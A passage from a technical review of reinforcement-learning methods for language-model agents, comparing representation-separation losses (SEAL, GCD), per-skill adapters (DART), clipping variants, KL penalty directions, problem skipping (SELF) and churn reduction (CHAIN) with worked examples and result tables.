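SEAL attaches a small classifier to the network. For each token the agent writes, the classifier reads the hidden state and estimates the probability that the token comes from a successful attempt. Every token in an attempt has the same label, *z*, which is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The loss is

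$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} - \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i,t} \big[ z_i \log p_{i,t} + (1 - z_i) \log (1 - p_{i,t}) \big]$$

where *p<sub>i,t</sub>* is the classifier's estimate for token *t* of attempt *i*, *N* is the total number of tokens, and α sets how much the classification counts. If the classifier estimates 0.9, the token adds 0.105 to the sum when the attempt succeeded and 2.30 when it failed. The gradient passes through the classifier into the agent's network, which learns to make the two kinds of attempt easier to tell apart. After training, the agent no longer needs the classifier.

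These labels are crude, because a needless look into a drawer counts as correct if the agent went on to succeed. Two attempts that begin with the same words have identical hidden states until their texts diverge, so no classifier can tell them apart before that point.

Still, SEAL improved average success in all 16 of the paper's main comparisons, which cover four models, two training methods and two environments. The ALFWorld figures below are averages of the success rates on the six types of task.

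| Model and method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with SEAL | WebShop | WebShop with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B, GRPO | 82.6% | 89.3% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B, GiGPO | 85.4% | 93.1% | 75.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 87.2% | 94.4% | 73.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 87.0% | 89.8% | 71.9% | 80.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, GRPO | 91.1% | 95.7% | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B, GiGPO | 92.3% | 95.0% | 71.9% | 78.9% |
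| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 81.0% | 83.8% | 77.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 89.6% | 90.7% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

SEAL made the largest difference for the smallest Llama model on WebShop. With GRPO alone, the model's score collapsed to zero after an entropy surge, but with SEAL added it reached 79.7 per cent. The same model reached 75.0 per cent with GiGPO and no SEAL, so most of the 80-point difference comes from avoiding one collapse. Repeated runs would show how often the collapse happens and how reliably SEAL prevents it.

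Li and colleagues repeated the GRPO comparisons for two larger models. Over three runs, SEAL raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's WebShop success from 67.1 to 77.0 per cent, well beyond the variation between runs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by only 1.2 points on ALFWorld and 0.8 on WebShop, which is within that variation.

SEAL also lowered success rates in 15 of the 48 comparisons on individual types of ALFWorld task, which the averages don't show. The smallest Llama model's success rate fell from 93.3 to 83.3 per cent at heating under GRPO, and from 91.4 to 83.3 per cent at placing a single object under GiGPO. Under GRPO, the Qwen 7-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at placing two objects, its weakest task.

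SEAL improved success at cooling in all eight comparisons, by 13 points on average, while success at heating fell in four and was almost unchanged on average. This would be expected if heating had been interfering with cooling and SEAL reduced the interference. But success at cooling started lower, at 80 per cent against 89, so it had more room to rise. Judging by the percentages, each test also appears to have had only 10 to 18 heating tasks, so a single task could change the heating success rate by 6 to 10 points.

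All six types of task appear in both training and testing, so these results do not show whether SEAL helps with unseen types. The closest evidence comes from agents that answer questions with a search engine, which were trained on two collections of questions and tested on those two and five others. SEAL raised the Llama 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 2.8 points on the familiar collections and 4.5 on the unfamiliar ones. For the Qwen 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.2 and 2.1 points. SEAL therefore seems to help more on unfamiliar questions, but an agent answers these in much the same way as familiar ones, which is a smaller change than having to use the fridge for the first time after learning to heat things.

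### A good classifier need not separate the representations

A network can learn to tell good actions from bad without making its representations of similar states much less similar. In the kitchen example, the representations were (1, 0.2) for heating and (1, −0.2) for cooling, and 92 per cent of the change caused by a heating update carried over to cooling. Suppose a classifier has to label the microwave good in the heating state and bad in the cooling state. It can give the first number zero weight and multiply the second by 25, which produces scores of +5 and −5. These scores give the right label a probability of 99.3 per cent in both states. The representations have not changed, so 92 per cent of the change caused by a heating update still carries over to cooling.

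Training can reduce the classification loss by giving the classifier larger weights, moving the representations apart, or both, so a low loss is not enough to tell which has happened. If training moved the representations apart by raising the size of the second number in each from 0.2 to 0.5, the leak would fall to 60 per cent. At 1, it would disappear.

A classifier may also separate attempts using information unrelated to choosing an appliance. Liu and colleagues' household prompt includes the number of steps the agent has taken. Failed attempts usually run longer, so a high step count predicts failure well. A network could classify many tokens correctly by relying more on that number, but this would not help it distinguish heating from cooling.

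Researchers therefore need to measure whether the representations separate. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues used the last-layer formula to estimate how strongly samples influence one another, and compared pairs of the same kind (both good or both bad) with mixed pairs. The gap between the two grew much larger with GCD than with GRPO or GiGPO, which is good evidence that GCD changes the last-layer influence in the intended direction. However, the estimate leaves out the earlier layers, and the comparison does not show that the change caused the higher success rates. Anything that makes an agent better at recognising a mistake might both widen the gap and improve its choices.

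Li and colleagues report smoother entropy and fewer repeated sentences with SEAL, but they do not report gradient inner products for the agents trained with it. SEAL could have reduced interference, or its extra loss could have stabilised training in some other way.

The agent's own judgements also make separated representations a less convincing explanation for GCD's gains on unseen ALFWorld task types, where it improved success most. The agent judged only 62.1 per cent of actions correctly on these tasks, and guessing would get 50 per cent if good and bad actions were equally common. Its representations might still be better separated than its written answers suggest, because a model can fail to put into words a distinction that affects what it does.

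Another explanation fits the low accuracy better. GCD's labels also train the agent not to go in circles, which is useful in any household task. An agent that wastes fewer steps has more time to find the apple and to recover from a mistaken trip to the microwave. It could therefore succeed more often at cooling without being any better at recognising that the microwave is the wrong appliance.

### Grouping states by the behaviour they call for

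The idea of shaping representations around the right action is older than language-model agents. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) addresses almost the opposite problem, in which states look different but call for the same action. Its main example is a simple video game in which the agent moves right and must jump at exactly the right distance from an obstacle. The obstacle can be in 26 places and the floor at 11 heights, which makes 286 tasks. The agent trains on 18 and is tested on the other 268.

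The researchers define the distance between two states by comparing the best actions there and in the states that follow. If every action has a single predictable outcome, the distance is

$$d(x, y) = D\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma \, d(x_{\text{next}}, y_{\text{next}})$$

Here π\* is the best policy, *D* is 0 if π\* chooses the same action in both states and 1 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. The network then learns *policy similarity embeddings*. Training pulls the representation of each state in one task towards that of the closest state in another task and pushes it away from the rest.

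In the kitchen, this method would push apart "holding an apple, heat it" and "holding an apple, cool it" because their best actions differ. It would also push apart some earlier states whose best actions are the same. Suppose heating and cooling call for different actions at only one step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The distance between the two tasks' states is 1 at that step and 0.73 three steps earlier, when the agent should find the apple in both tasks. Separating those earlier states could prevent useful transfer, like the transfer that seemed to occur between Huang and colleagues' two mug tasks before the robot had to turn left or right. A smaller discount factor would reduce this side effect.

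The table gives the share of unseen jumping tasks that agents solved, averaged over 100 runs. The training tasks are spread out in the "wide" arrangement and close together in the "narrow" one, where the agent has to extrapolate.

| | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| Policy similarity embeddings | 33.6% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| Randomly altered images | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
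| Altered images and embeddings | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

The embeddings helped greatly in most cases, though on their own they did nothing for the narrow arrangement.

A variation with coloured obstacles resembles the heating and cooling problem more closely. The agent has to jump over red obstacles but strike green ones, so two nearly identical images require different actions. Randomly altering the images now hurt performance on the red obstacles because it taught the agent to ignore colour. Adding the embeddings improved the results because they group states by the right action and so preserve the difference between red and green.

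Agarwal and colleagues also ran controls that GCD and SEAL lack. In one, they kept the training procedure but grouped states by expected reward instead of by the best action. With altered images in the wide arrangement, success fell to 23.1 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for altered images alone. In another, they kept the right distances but used a different procedure to learn them, and success was also low, at 17.5 per cent. An extra task on the representations therefore does not always help, and the wrong grouping can seriously reduce success.

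The method performed nearly as well when the researchers computed the distances used for grouping from policies that took the wrong action up to 40 per cent of the time. GCD might therefore also work with imperfect labels, although the jumping agent has only two actions.

In another experiment, they checked whether the benefit came just from extra information. Simulated robots trained in front of two background videos and then had to move in front of 30 unfamiliar ones. The best policies were unknown, so they computed the distances from previously trained policies. To make the comparison fair, they started the baseline agent from those same policies. The embeddings still gave higher scores on all six tasks, including 829 against 709 for a walking robot. A similar control would be a strong test of GCD, because its agent learns from labels that the GRPO agent never receives.

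### Separate parameters for reasoning and tool use

Another way to stop updates from interfering is to give them different parameters to change. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, do this for agents that reason and then call a tool such as a search engine. Their method, DART, freezes the original network and adds two small sets of trainable weights, called adapters. One is active while the agent reasons, and the other takes over when it writes a marker that opens a tool call. In each layer, the output for a hidden state *h* becomes

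$$h' = Wh + B_u A_u h$$

where *W* holds the frozen weights, and *B<sub>u</sub>* and *A<sub>u</sub>* are the two small matrices of whichever adapter is active.

If an update to one adapter involves none of the other's parameters, the inner product of their gradients is always zero. In practice, this separation may be incomplete because a tool-call token attends to the reasoning before it. Its gradient can therefore reach the reasoning adapter through the attention layers unless the training code blocks it.

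Li, Yi and colleagues first tested whether reasoning and tool use compete. They trained one model on the reasoning tokens alone, one on the tool tokens alone and one on both, and measured accuracy on each question over 50 answers. They then compared the jointly trained model with what they would expect if the benefits of the two kinds of training simply added up in log-odds:

$$\lambda = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{reasoning}} - z_{\text{tool}} + z_{\text{base}}$$

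Each *z* is the log-odds of a correct answer. The result was negative for most questions, which the researchers interpret as interference.

λ can also be negative when joint training works well. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, and training on either reasoning or tool use alone raises this to 80 per cent. Adding the two gains gives a prediction of 98.5 per cent for joint training. If the jointly trained model reaches 95 per cent, λ is −1.2, even though the model is better than both specialised models. The negative values were concentrated on questions that each skill could solve alone, where the gains are most likely to overlap.

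The gradient measurements do not clearly show a conflict either. The gradients for reasoning and tool use were nearly at right angles, so by the influence formula, a small update for one skill should barely affect the other. If two gradients of length 1 meet at right angles, a small step along their sum improves each skill as much as a step along its own gradient would. Averaging them halves both improvements, as halving the learning rate would. This does not support the researchers' argument that averaging gives a compromise that suits neither skill. The skills could still compete because of large steps, Adam, or a limit on the size of the total gradient.

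DART's results are more persuasive than this explanation. On seven question sets, the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model answered 39.9 per cent correctly when trained with DART, compared with 33.6 per cent with ordinary GRPO and 36.2 per cent with a method that mixes several adapters. A single adapter with as many parameters as DART's two performed about as well as ordinary GRPO, so the gain does not come from extra capacity or simply from using adapters. Two separate models, one for each skill, did only slightly better than DART.

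DART also answered more accurately than the GRPO agent when both received the same search results, which suggests that its reasoning had improved as well as its searching. But Deng and colleagues' LLDS produced a larger gain in the same kind of model with all its parameters shared, so a gain of this size does not require separate parameters.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that learning the two skills together is useful. The researchers combined DART's reasoning adapter with the original model, which handled tool calls. This combination answered 35.9 per cent of one collection's questions correctly, against 32.4 per cent when a separately trained reasoning model replaced the adapter. DART's tool adapter had a larger advantage over a separately trained tool model, 28.3 against 21.2 per cent. Each adapter presumably benefited because the other improved during training, even though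 the two had separate parameters.

DART would not stop an agent that has learned heating tasks from using the microwave to cool an apple, because "go to microwave 1" is a command in both heating and cooling tasks and the same adapter would learn it. Giving each type of task its own adapter would prevent this, but the agent would then have no trained adapter for an unseen type and could not reuse what it had learned about finding apples in other types of task.

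### Experiments that could identify the cause

Researchers could test whether GCD's labels explain its success by giving the same labels to ordinary GRPO as rewards for individual steps, without training the agent as a judge. If this agent did as well as GCD on unseen types, the judging task would be unnecessary. If GCD did better, the advantage would have to come from how the judging task uses the labels.

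The judging task may also help simply because it adds training. A useful control would have the agent judge something irrelevant, such as whether the observation mentions a drawer, for the same number of updates. Another would continue the prediction task from the 3-billion-parameter model's cold start throughout reinforcement learning, as GCD does with its judgements. The prediction agent practises that task on 100 samples and then stops, while the GCD agent keeps judging until the end of training.

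SEAL's labels contain only information already available to GRPO, so SEAL could help test whether outcome labels alone can produce GCD's gains on unseen task types. Researchers could train it on ALFWorld without cooling tasks and then test it on cooling. They would also need to check that SEAL had made the relevant representations less similar.

None of these experiments measures interference directly. To do so, researchers could take a GRPO agent and a GCD agent that are equally good at heating, give both the same small update on successful heating attempts, and measure how much the log-odds of choosing the microwave rise in heating tasks and in cooling tasks. If GCD works as intended, a smaller fraction of the rise should carry over to cooling tasks than with GRPO. Repeating this with agents from many training runs would show whether those with the least carry-over are also the most successful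 on unseen task types, and whether this holds among agents that are equally good at avoiding loops.

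## Limiting how far each update changes behaviour

GCD and SEAL are designed to change how the network represents states. Other remedies instead limit how far an update can move the policy. The simplest is a lower learning rate, but it weakens the intended change as much as the unintended change in similar states.

### What smaller steps can and cannot do

Suppose the agent trains on action *a* in state *s*, and let *g* be the gradient of that action's log-probability. Let *g′* be the gradient for action *a′* in another state *s′*. The influence formula gives both the intended change and the leaked one:

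$$\Delta \log \pi(a \mid s) \approx \alpha A \, |g|^2, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(a' \mid s') \approx \alpha A \, \langle g, g' \rangle$$

Dividing the second by the first gives ⟨*g*, *g′*⟩ / |*g*|². The learning rate α cancels, so to first order, changing the step size does not improve the ratio.

In the kitchen example with the original representations, a heating update changes the logit gap in the cooling state 92 per cent as much as in the heating state, whatever the learning rate. At a rate of 1, a single update raises the probability of choosing the microwave to 74 per cent for heating and 72 per cent for cooling. At a rate of 0.1, the agent needs 13 or 14 updates to reach 74 per cent for heating, and by then the probability for cooling is again about 72 per cent.

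Smaller steps still have advantages. They overshoot less, because the first-order approximation is more accurate, and they allow more time for corrective samples to arrive. Suppose ten heating updates come before the first cooling task. At a rate of 1, the agent then chooses the microwave 94 per cent of the time when cooling, so there is a 63 per cent chance that it never tries the fridge in its eight attempts and GRPO learns nothing from the group. At a rate of 0.1, the agent chooses the microwave 68 per cent of the time, and the chance falls to 5 per cent. However, the agent also learns more slowly at the lower rate, heating food correctly 70 per cent of the time instead of 96.

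Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, tested lower learning rates as a remedy for churn, which is the change in a network's outputs for states outside the training batch. With TD3, a method for continuous control, halving the rate cut the final score of a simulated two-legged walker from 4,059 to 2,775, and dividing it by ten cut the score to 1,314. A four-legged robot also did worse. But halving the rate helped DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, in both games tested. They conclude that slower learning does not solve the problem. The TD3 results support this, although those agents may have needed longer training.

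### Why clipping misses other states

A trust region is a set of policies close enough to the one that collected the data for the data to remain a reliable guide. PPO approximates it by clipping, and GRPO does the same. Both compare an action's current probability with its probability when the agent took it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

They then maximise the smaller of two quantities:

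$$\min\big(\rho A, \; \text{clip}(\rho, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon) \, A\big)$$

Here "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common value of ε is 0.2. If the old policy chose the microwave with probability 0.5, the limits on the new probability are 0.4 and 0.6. After a success, raising the probability above 0.6 no longer improves the objective, so the gradient from that action becomes zero. After a failure, the gradient becomes zero below 0.4. If other updates lower a rewarded action's probability, say to 0.3, its gradient remains and can raise the probability again.

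Clipping does not limit the first step on a batch, because every ratio starts at 1. In the kitchen example, the first heating update at a learning rate of 1 raises the ratio to 1.48, and clipping only prevents a second update. At a rate of 0.1, the agent can reuse the same success five times before clipping stops further updates. The probability of choosing the microwave is then 0.615 for heating and 0.607 for cooling, and both are outside the clipping range. The batch contains no cooling attempt, so the objective includes no ratio for that state and would not have limited any change there.

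Tang and Berseth note that even states used earlier in training can end up outside the clipping range. Suppose one update multiplies an action's probability by 1.15, and a later update for another state multiplies it by 1.1, for a total ratio of 1.265. If the action was a success, clipping removes the gradient that would raise the probability further but adds none to lower it.

Nguyen and colleagues checked this in their mathematics models, using the fixed probing set of solutions described earlier. With ε at 0.2, violations of the clipping range stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on the probing set. They conclude that clipping has little influence on data outside the batch.

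Their training settings suggest that clipping may have had little influence inside the batch as well. They collected solutions to 64 problems at a time and used 64 problems per update. If they used each batch only once, every ratio was exactly 1 when they computed the gradient, so clipping never took effect. In that case, the experiment would still show that updates increasingly change the policy on other problems, but it would be a weak test of what clipping can do when it is active.

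### Clipping in language-model agents

Clipping matters more when an agent makes several updates on the same attempts. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of clipping in a 4-billion-parameter model first trained to imitate its own successful attempts. Ordinary GRPO clips each token separately. CISPO limits the ratio but keeps the gradient of tokens outside the range, and SAPO gradually weakens that gradient instead of cutting it off. GSPO averages the log-ratios of the tokens in a response and clips the response as a whole.

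| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4% | 57.7% | 83.9% |
| CISPO | 54.4% | 54.7% | 26.0% |
| SAPO | 25.2% | 52.1% | 30.3% |
| GSPO | 78.6% | 72.5% | 82.2% |

CISPO and SAPO improved faster than GRPO at first, then collapsed in ALFWorld at around step 130. As SAPO collapsed, more tokens fell outside the usual range, mostly tokens from failed attempts with ratios below the lower limit. Training had already made these responses less likely, and the tolerant clipping kept penalising them. This fits the earlier analysis, in which penalties do more damage when the response is already improbable.

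To test the diagnosis, Wang and colleagues left failed responses out of the updates if their average log-probability had fallen too far since the agent wrote them. They compared this masking with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model and with larger update batches. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld.

| | Original | Stronger drift penalty | Larger batches | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
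| CISPO | 54.4% | 38.5% | 21.6% | 78.9% |
| SAPO | 25.2% | 48.1% | 64.3% | 76.9% |

Masking worked best for both methods, which is good evidence that these penalties drove the collapse. They could have done so by lowering the probability of similar correct responses or by concentrating probability on a few bad ones, and this result doesn't distinguish between the two. Masking the same number of failed responses at random would test whether the choice of responses matters or the agent just needed fewer penalties.

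Training on older data also reduced performance. When the agent collected 32 groups of attempts before updating, instead of eight, its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 60.8 to 52.7 per cent. With more groups, later updates use attempts from a policy that has since changed.

The researchers' own method, SAMPO, combines GSPO's clipping with GiGPO's step-level advantages and discards groups in which every attempt has the same outcome. It reached 92.7 per cent in ALFWorld. Since GSPO alone reached 78.6 per cent, much of the gain over GRPO seems to come from clipping whole responses. This clipping makes training more stable, but GSPO computes ratios only for responses in the batch, so it does not directly limit how much an update on heating changes behaviour on cooling.

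### Two ways to measure drift

The penalty for drifting from the original model is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives different results depending on which policy comes first. With π<sub>0</sub> as the original policy and π as the new one, the two forms are

$$\text{reverse: } \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}, \qquad \text{forward: } \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

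The reverse form weights each answer by how often the new policy gives it, and the forward form by how often the original policy did. Suppose the original policy gave two correct answers equally often, and training is pushing the probability of the second towards zero. The last two columns show how strongly each penalty pulls the second answer's log-odds back up.

| New probability of second answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Pull from reverse | Pull from forward |
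|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.045 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

As the second answer's probability approaches zero, the reverse penalty levels off at 0.693 and its pull fades to almost nothing, while the forward penalty grows without limit and its pull gets slightly stronger. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, the forward penalty pulls about 72 times as hard as the reverse penalty. Sampling makes the difference larger in practice. Trainers estimate the reverse penalty from the new model's answers, and only one in a thousand of those would be the second answer. They can estimate the forward penalty from the original model's answers, half of which are the second answer.

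The forward form protects wrong answers as well as right ones, so it would have resisted the removal of the second answer even if that answer had been a mistake. It also gives little protection to a correct answer that the original model rarely gave. Like clipping, each penalty acts directly only on the problems for which the trainer computes it.

A moderate KL penalty can help agents. Adding one to Wang and colleagues' GRPO baseline raised ALFWorld success by 18.1 points, although the stronger penalty in the table above made CISPO worse.

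The direction of the penalty may matter less for accuracy than the two-answer example suggests. *LLM Reasoning Post-Training*, a 2026 project page, compares reverse and forward versions of the SDPG method on a 4-billion-parameter model. After 400 steps, both scored 38.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition. The forward version was 2.0 points ahead on the 2025 AIME and 0.5 points behind on AMC. These figures measure average accuracy, whereas a forward penalty should mainly help with coverage, because it preserves answers the model now rarely gives.

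### Skipping problems the model can already solve

Nguyen and colleagues combine a forward penalty with a rule about which problems to train on. Their method, SELF, first has the model write its *greedy* answer to each problem, choosing the most likely token at every step. If that answer is correct, SELF skips the problem. Otherwise the model trains on sampled answers as usual. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ \mathbf{1}\{\text{greedy answer to } x \text{ is wrong}\} \; r(x, y) \big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

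where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to problem *x*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. As printed in the paper, the condition in this equation selects problems whose greedy answer is right. That is probably a slip. The text states the opposite, and SELF's average reward during training was lower than GRPO's, as it should be for a method that trains on harder problems.

Skipping problems the model already solves almost every time removes updates from which it would learn little. Under GRPO these updates can still be large, because a single failure among eight attempts gets an advantage of −2.65. The table averages the paper's results over four mathematics tests. Coverage is the share of problems solved at least once in 100 or more attempts.

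| Model | | Original | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Single attempt | 22.5% | 30.1% | 29.1% |
| | Coverage | 77.5% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Single attempt | 23.8% | 38.0% | 37.7% |
| | Coverage | 78.1% | 74.2% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Single attempt | 9.7% | 20.5% | 20.8% |
| | Coverage | 60.6% | 53.4% | 63.0% |

SELF had higher coverage than GRPO in all 12 pairings of model and test, and higher than the original model in nine. Its single-attempt accuracy was a little lower than GRPO's in seven of the 12. On Minerva, GRPO reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's coverage, while SELF raised it by almost five points, to 71.7 per cent.

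On the probing set, updates with SELF also changed the probabilities of solutions to other problems less, correct solutions lost less probability, and fewer ratios fell outside the clipping range. SELF's accuracy almost matched GRPO's, so these differences did not arise because the model hardly learned. Generating the greedy answers takes extra time, but SELF computes updates for fewer problems, so its total running time was about the same.

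It is less clear which half of SELF produces its gain. The forward penalty's weight is only 0.0001, although its actual strength also depends on how the code scales the two terms. In the overtraining study described earlier, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised coverage by training only on problems with no observed success, which suggests that the choice of problems could account for much of SELF's gain. Running SELF with each half removed in turn would show how much each contributes.

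In the kitchen example, the first heating update makes the microwave the more likely choice in both the heating and cooling states. An agent that always took its most likely action would then use the microwave to cool food, and SELF's greedy rule would take effect too late to prevent this. SELF would skip further heating updates, so the microwave would not become any more likely in the cooling state. Cooling practice would correct the error, and SELF would not skip it, because the greedy choice in that state is wrong.

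### Penalising changes outside the batch

A more direct approach is to penalise changes in the network's outputs on some states outside the training batch. Tang and Berseth did this in 2024 with CHAIN (Churn Approximated Reduction).

Tang and Berseth designed their method for agents that have one network to predict future rewards and another to choose actions. Updating the value network for some states also changes its predictions for others (*value churn*), and the policy then learns from those altered predictions. Updating the policy network likewise changes the actions chosen in other states (*policy churn*), which changes the targets for the next value update. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect and argue that the errors can build up over many updates. GRPO has no value network, so only policy churn applies to it.

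At each update, CHAIN draws a second batch of stored states, *B*<sub>ref</sub>, and adds a penalty for how far the policy has moved on them:

$$L_{\text{PC}} = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|} \sum_{\bar{s} \in B_{\text{ref}}} d\big(\pi_t(\bar{s}), \, \pi_{t-1}(\bar{s})\big)$$

Here *d* is a distance measure such as the KL divergence, and π<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the policy one update earlier. A similar term penalises squared changes in predicted values. Ideally the penalty would compare the current policy with the next one, but that policy doesn't exist yet. CHAIN therefore partly reverses the churn from the last update instead of preventing churn from the next. If a heating update had raised the microwave's probability for cooling from 0.5 to 0.72, and the reference batch included that cooling state, the next update would pull the probability back towards 0.5.

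CHAIN reduced churn in every type of agent tested. DoubleDQN scored higher with it in simplified Atari games, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. PPO improved on most of the simulated robots, but on some, such as Hopper and Walker2d, the standard-sized agents did about as well without CHAIN. The gains were larger when the networks were four times as wide. The table gives average scores over six runs.

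| Robot | PPO, standard width | PPO, four times wider | PPO, four times wider, with CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,238 | 3,014 | 4,917 |
| Humanoid | 1,620 | 2,998 | 4,831 |
| Walker2d | 3,317 | 3,795 | 4,668 |

Wider PPO networks had more policy churn, so it makes sense that they benefited more from CHAIN. But any extra limit on updates might help a large network that is learning unstably. Applying an equally strong penalty to states in the training batch would show whether it matters that CHAIN's reference states come from outside the batch.

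CHAIN's penalty weight also needs tuning. The best weight for PPO was about 50 on one robot and between 1,000 and 10,000 on another. Tang and Berseth therefore added a rule that adjusts the weight automatically, but they had to change a setting in that rule between sets of tasks. Penalising both kinds of churn together did not easily improve on penalising only one.

In 2025 the two researchers and three colleagues applied churn reduction to agents that learn a sequence of tasks, a setting in which networks tend to lose the ability to learn anything new. The closest equivalents for language models are SELF's forward penalty and Deng and colleagues' LLDS. LLDS penalises falls in the probability of successful attempts, but only for attempts in the batch.

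A language-model version of CHAIN would need prompts from other tasks, but no rewards for them, because the penalty only compares two sets of probabilities. The penalty could limit how much updates from heating tasks change an ALFWorld agent's responses to cooling prompts, even if the agent never attempts a cooling task. This would preserve the agent's existing knowledge of fridges but not teach it anything new about cooling.

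### What the constraints cost

A penalty on changes in other states, unlike a smaller step, can improve the ratio of intended to leaked change. In the kitchen example, if a strict constraint forbids any change in the cooling state, the heating update can use only the part of its gradient that does not affect that state. This removes the leak, but the agent's first step widens the logit gap for heating by only 0.15 instead of 1.04, about a seventh as much. The probability of the microwave rises to 54 per cent instead of 74.

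The same constraint would block positive transfer. Suppose the reference batch also includes a state where the agent is holding a potato that it has to heat, and the network represents this state exactly as it represents the apple. No update to the last layer can then improve the agent's choice for the apple without changing it for the potato, so a strict constraint would stop learning altogether. CHAIN's softer penalty would only slow it down. Both methods restrict helpful changes as well as harmful ones, because neither uses any information about which action is right in the reference state.

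Tang and Berseth's measurements suggest that helpful changes are common. In TD3 and SAC, another continuous-control method, policy churn on average moved the agent towards actions with higher predicted value, even in states outside the batch. These predictions may be wrong, because the network that makes them is also churning. CHAIN improved many of these agents even though it suppressed changes that looked beneficial on average, so it is hard to say why it works. Tang and Berseth list churn's good and bad effects on generalisation as an open problem.

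Reducing churn can also reduce exploration, as the Atari experiments showed. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn explores differently from random actions. The next greedy move often undoes a single random one, whereas a changed policy can pursue a different course for several steps. But an agent may not need much churn to explore this way, since DQN still learned without random actions when they trained it with the gap-widening algorithm, which reduces churn.
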